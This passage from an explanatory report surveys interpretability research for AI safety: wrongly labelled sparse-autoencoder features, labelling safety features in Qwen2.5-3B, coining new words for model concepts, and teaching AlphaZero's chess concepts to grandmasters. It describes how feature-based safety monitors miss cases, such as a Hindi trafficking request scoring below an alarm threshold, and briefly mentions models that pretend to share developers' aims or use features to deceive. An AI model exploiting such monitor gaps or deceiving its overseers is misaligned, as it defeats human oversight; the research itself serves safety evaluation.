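Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. One layer had five features with labels about coffee. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that fitted it especially well, such as "cold brew" for the label about wine and coffee. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets. Features in three layers shared the label "references to coffee" but were active on different words and had different effects when strengthened.

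The researchers picked these examples to illustrate problems, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels fail. The researchers argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use features for safety.

### Enforcing a rule on a feature with the wrong label

An engineer who worries that a model will encourage people to take dangerous risks might suppress its feature about exposure to hazards. Ronge and colleagues suppressed this feature strongly. Before the change, the model continued a sentence about chemical experiments with advice to wear protective glasses. Afterward, it wrote about pouring chemicals properly and didn't mention glasses. It also avoided the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. These are single examples, but they show how a rule meant to reduce danger could remove a warning.

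The damage depends on what the rule does when the feature is active. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requests concern dangerous exposure, and the feature is active on 40 of them and on 60 requests about photography or new ideas. A rule that raises an alarm will do so 100 times, and a person who reviews the alarms will soon notice that most are false. A rule that suppresses the feature changes the model's answers to all 100 requests, possibly without anyone noticing. Both rules miss the other ten dangerous requests.

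A wrong label can also make testing less effective than having no label. An engineer who believes the label will test the rule on texts about hazards, and the rule will pass. Without a label, the engineer would have to read the texts that activate the feature, and might well find some about photography. But a label also implies which inputs should activate the feature, and Ronge and colleagues could spot the mistake about coffins by checking this, which isn't possible with an unnamed feature.

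### What labelling safety features costs and covers

An engineer could limit these problems by labelling fewer features and testing them more carefully. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Alibaba, labelling 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

To find candidate features, the researchers prepared 10,000 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair were as similar as possible, but only one contained the concept of interest. The researchers kept features that were active on enough of the requests with the concept and on few of those without it. A reasoning model then wrote the labels.

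Testing the labels takes a lot of computing, because a model normally has to estimate the feature's strength on every token. Weng and colleagues divided each text into eight segments and asked the model only whether the feature was active in each one. This cut the tokens the model had to generate by about 55 per cent, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the full test.

The labels were only moderately accurate. The researchers used three models to write labels. For the best of them, DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between predicted and actual strengths was 0.33, which accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in a feature's strength. The researchers treat a label as interpretable if its correlation is above 0.2. 80 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's labels passed, compared with 43 per cent for QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, so whether a feature counts as named can depend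 on which model labels it.

The number of labelled safety features also depended on the SAE's settings. In one layer, an SAE with 20,480 features yielded 366 labelled safety features when 20 features were active at a time, 1,160 with 200 active, and none with 2,000 active. The last setting reconstructed the activations most accurately, so a developer who chose an SAE for its accuracy would have had no labelled safety features to write rules over.

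Features with suitable labels can still miss relevant cases. Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 pornographic websites and found three features that tracked its recognition of them. All three were barely active for OnlyFans, although the model was highly confident that it was an adult site. They also gave the model a request about child trafficking in English and in Hindi. The strength of one feature for sexual exploitation was 0.47 in English and 0.18 in Hindi. The model refused the English request but gave a harmful answer to the Hindi one, which a rule that raised an alarm above 0.4 would have missed.

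The collection does not cover privacy leaks, models that copy themselves, or models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. The method could be extended to these dangers, but somebody would first have to describe them well enough to write the pairs of requests.

### The case for coining new words

Labels use existing vocabulary, and some may fail because no existing word fits the feature. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should coin new words, or neologisms, for concepts that existing vocabulary does not cover. They assume that humans and machines categorize the world differently. They expect a closer look to reveal differences even in categories that seem to match, such as positive and negative sentiment.

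They give several reasons for using a new word. It would let people refer to a complex concept briefly and combine it with other words. People keep using a word only if it is general enough to be useful in many situations and specific enough to be informative, so the words that last tend to have a useful level of detail. A new word also discourages people from assuming they already know what it means. OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked the tone of reviews fairly well. Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has discovered.

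To show that the idea can work, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim added new words to the vocabulary of a Gemma model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. They put each new word into requests and paired each request with a preferred answer and a worse one. They then trained the model to make the preferred answers more likely. Training changed only the new word's embedding, so the model answers requests without that word exactly as it did before.

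The first word stood for ensuring that an answer has the requested length. When the researchers asked in ordinary English for 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, the model never complied on their test questions. With the new word, many more answers had the right length.

The second word stood for variety. The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69 per cent chance of finding the right number within ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 per cent after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly increased its chance of success.

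Length and variety are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model. To test one of the model's own concepts, they had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them. They then trained a new word for "good" on the answers Gemma scored highest and lowest. When asked for "extremely good" answers in this new sense, Gemma wrote answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average. When asked for "extremely not good" ones, it wrote answers that it scored 3.2 on average. In one example, Gemma refused a request for a bad tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest.

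The difference of 0.6 points is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. It is also weak evidence that machines have concepts that existing words cannot describe, because the English phrase "answers that Gemma scores highly" describes what the new word means, and the researchers knew that description before they trained the word.

### Will scale or longer descriptions make new words unnecessary?

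Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but will probably widen once machines surpass them. Some people instead expect the gap to close as models grow, because larger models have become much better at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that changing one meaningless word in a request can still completely change a model's answer, for reasons people don't understand.

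The first part of the reply is consistent with the theory of natural latents, under which a machine that predicts better than people may need a category they lack. It is also consistent with the findings on converging networks, since networks could become more alike while moving away from human categories.

Others say existing words are enough, since people can describe something new by combining familiar terms. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that any concept may have such a description, but say it could be too long to be practical. People without a word for "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not form words like "houseboat".

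That argument works well for conversation but less well for safety rules. Software can store a definition of any length, and an inspector could read ten pages about a feature if they were accurate. If every concept has some description, an unnamed feature is one that nobody has described yet. A new word would make the feature easier to discuss but would not supply the missing description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept does not mean understanding it.

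They also argue that new words would still be needed even with a complete map of a model's features. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but still lack a satisfactory understanding of the animal. Engineers who had a complete list of features but no words for most of them could likewise fail to understand the model.

### Asking a model what a new word means

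In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words in Gemma 3 4B for seven simple kinds of answer, then asked the model what each word meant. They tested the model's descriptions by putting them into requests in place of the new words and checking whether its answers changed in the same way.

The table shows this change as a percentage of the difference between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples. A value above 100 per cent means the effect was stronger than in the examples.

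| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked almost as well as the words, but one cannot rely on them without testing them. For example, the word for the "like" concept made the model use "like" as often as in the examples, but the model's description of that word captured less than a third of the effect.

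A description can also pass the test and still mislead people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions then reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reduced the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because two models treat it as a request for brevity and people would not.

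Suppose a model labelled an unnamed feature "lack", and strengthening the feature shortened the model's answers, just as using the word did. An engineer could conclude that the label was correct, but a regulator could not tell from it that the feature shortens answers. Labels therefore have to be tested with people as well as with the model.

Engineers could try the method on an unnamed feature by collecting pairs of answers, one written with the feature active and one with it suppressed, training a new word on the difference, and asking the model to explain the word. The explanation would be a hypothesis about the feature. Without a separate check, it would be especially unreliable if the feature helped the model deceive people.

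### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a concept from examples without having a name for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that people did not have.

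They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had probably learned something that the weaker one had not. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with clearly worse ones. They then searched for a direction *v*, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied

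v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activation in the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activation in a worse one. If AlphaZero chose a plan in order to avoid something, they reversed the inequality. No part of this search required a description of the concept.

Most of the directions were useless or applied to only one position, so the researchers kept only those that another network could learn from. The student network was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's example positions. They trained the student on some of the examples and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

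The researchers then checked whether each concept was new to people. They tried to rebuild its direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in games between human players. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

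Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to learn three or four of the concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a name for a concept or learned which puzzles belonged together.

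| Grandmaster | Concepts | Puzzles solved before teaching | New puzzles solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to attack a square so that the opponent would push a pawn. It then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have moved it immediately. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later and still have the better position. The player who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the teaching and two afterwards. The researchers tried to describe the concept in words but warned that their description might not capture it fully.

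Teaching did not always work. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a 2023 version of the study, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but rejected its move in a later puzzle about the same concept. AlphaZero's move accepted a material deficit in return for more space, and the player expected the opponent to keep the extra material.

### How much the chess results prove

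The players' total rose from 13 puzzles to 24. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. But players can only gain or lose whole puzzles, and with these counts the standard error must be at least 0.32, so the result is less certain than the paper suggests.

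The experiment also had no comparison group. The student networks learned less from random positions, which shows that the choice of examples mattered for them, but no grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may simply have learned to look for surprising moves, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. They think the first is less likely for experienced players, who already look for unusual ideas routinely.

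Despite these doubts, the study is the best evidence here that people can learn at least part of a machine concept before anyone has named it. This matters for safety rules because people may be able to judge a feature that has no label. An inspector who had learned to recognise the feature from examples could notice when a new dictionary's version of it behaved differently.

The method would be hard to apply to many features. Four of the best chess players in the world spent time on thirteen concepts, and a large dictionary has millions of features. Chess also provides a clear standard of success, since AlphaZero's moves are nearly always better than a person's. A safety inspector could not treat the model's behaviour as the right answer, because the inspection is supposed to judge that behaviour.

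### Concepts that nobody can be taught

The study gives little evidence about concepts that people cannot learn, because the researchers kept only concepts that seemed easy to teach and didn't show the discarded 97.6 per cent to any player. Some of those may have been noise, and others may have been real concepts that a person could have learned but the student network could not. Players got worse on two of the concepts they were shown, but this doesn't prove that either is unteachable, since each player had limited time and only a few examples.

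New words don't remove this limit. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim say that a successful neologism must refer to a concept that people can learn with help. People could coin a word for a concept outside that range, but like the index number 34M/31164353, it would only let them point to the feature, not tell whether a new case belonged to it.

Engineers could test whether people can recognize an unnamed feature by showing inspectors texts that activate it and texts that do not, and asking them to sort new ones, including near misses. If the inspectors did much better than chance, they would have a shared category to discuss, even if none of them could define it. They would still need evidence about the feature's effects to decide whether it was dangerous. If the inspectors failed, a later test with better examples or more experienced inspectors might succeed, but until then no person could check by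 reading the inputs whether a rule over that feature was flagging the right ones.
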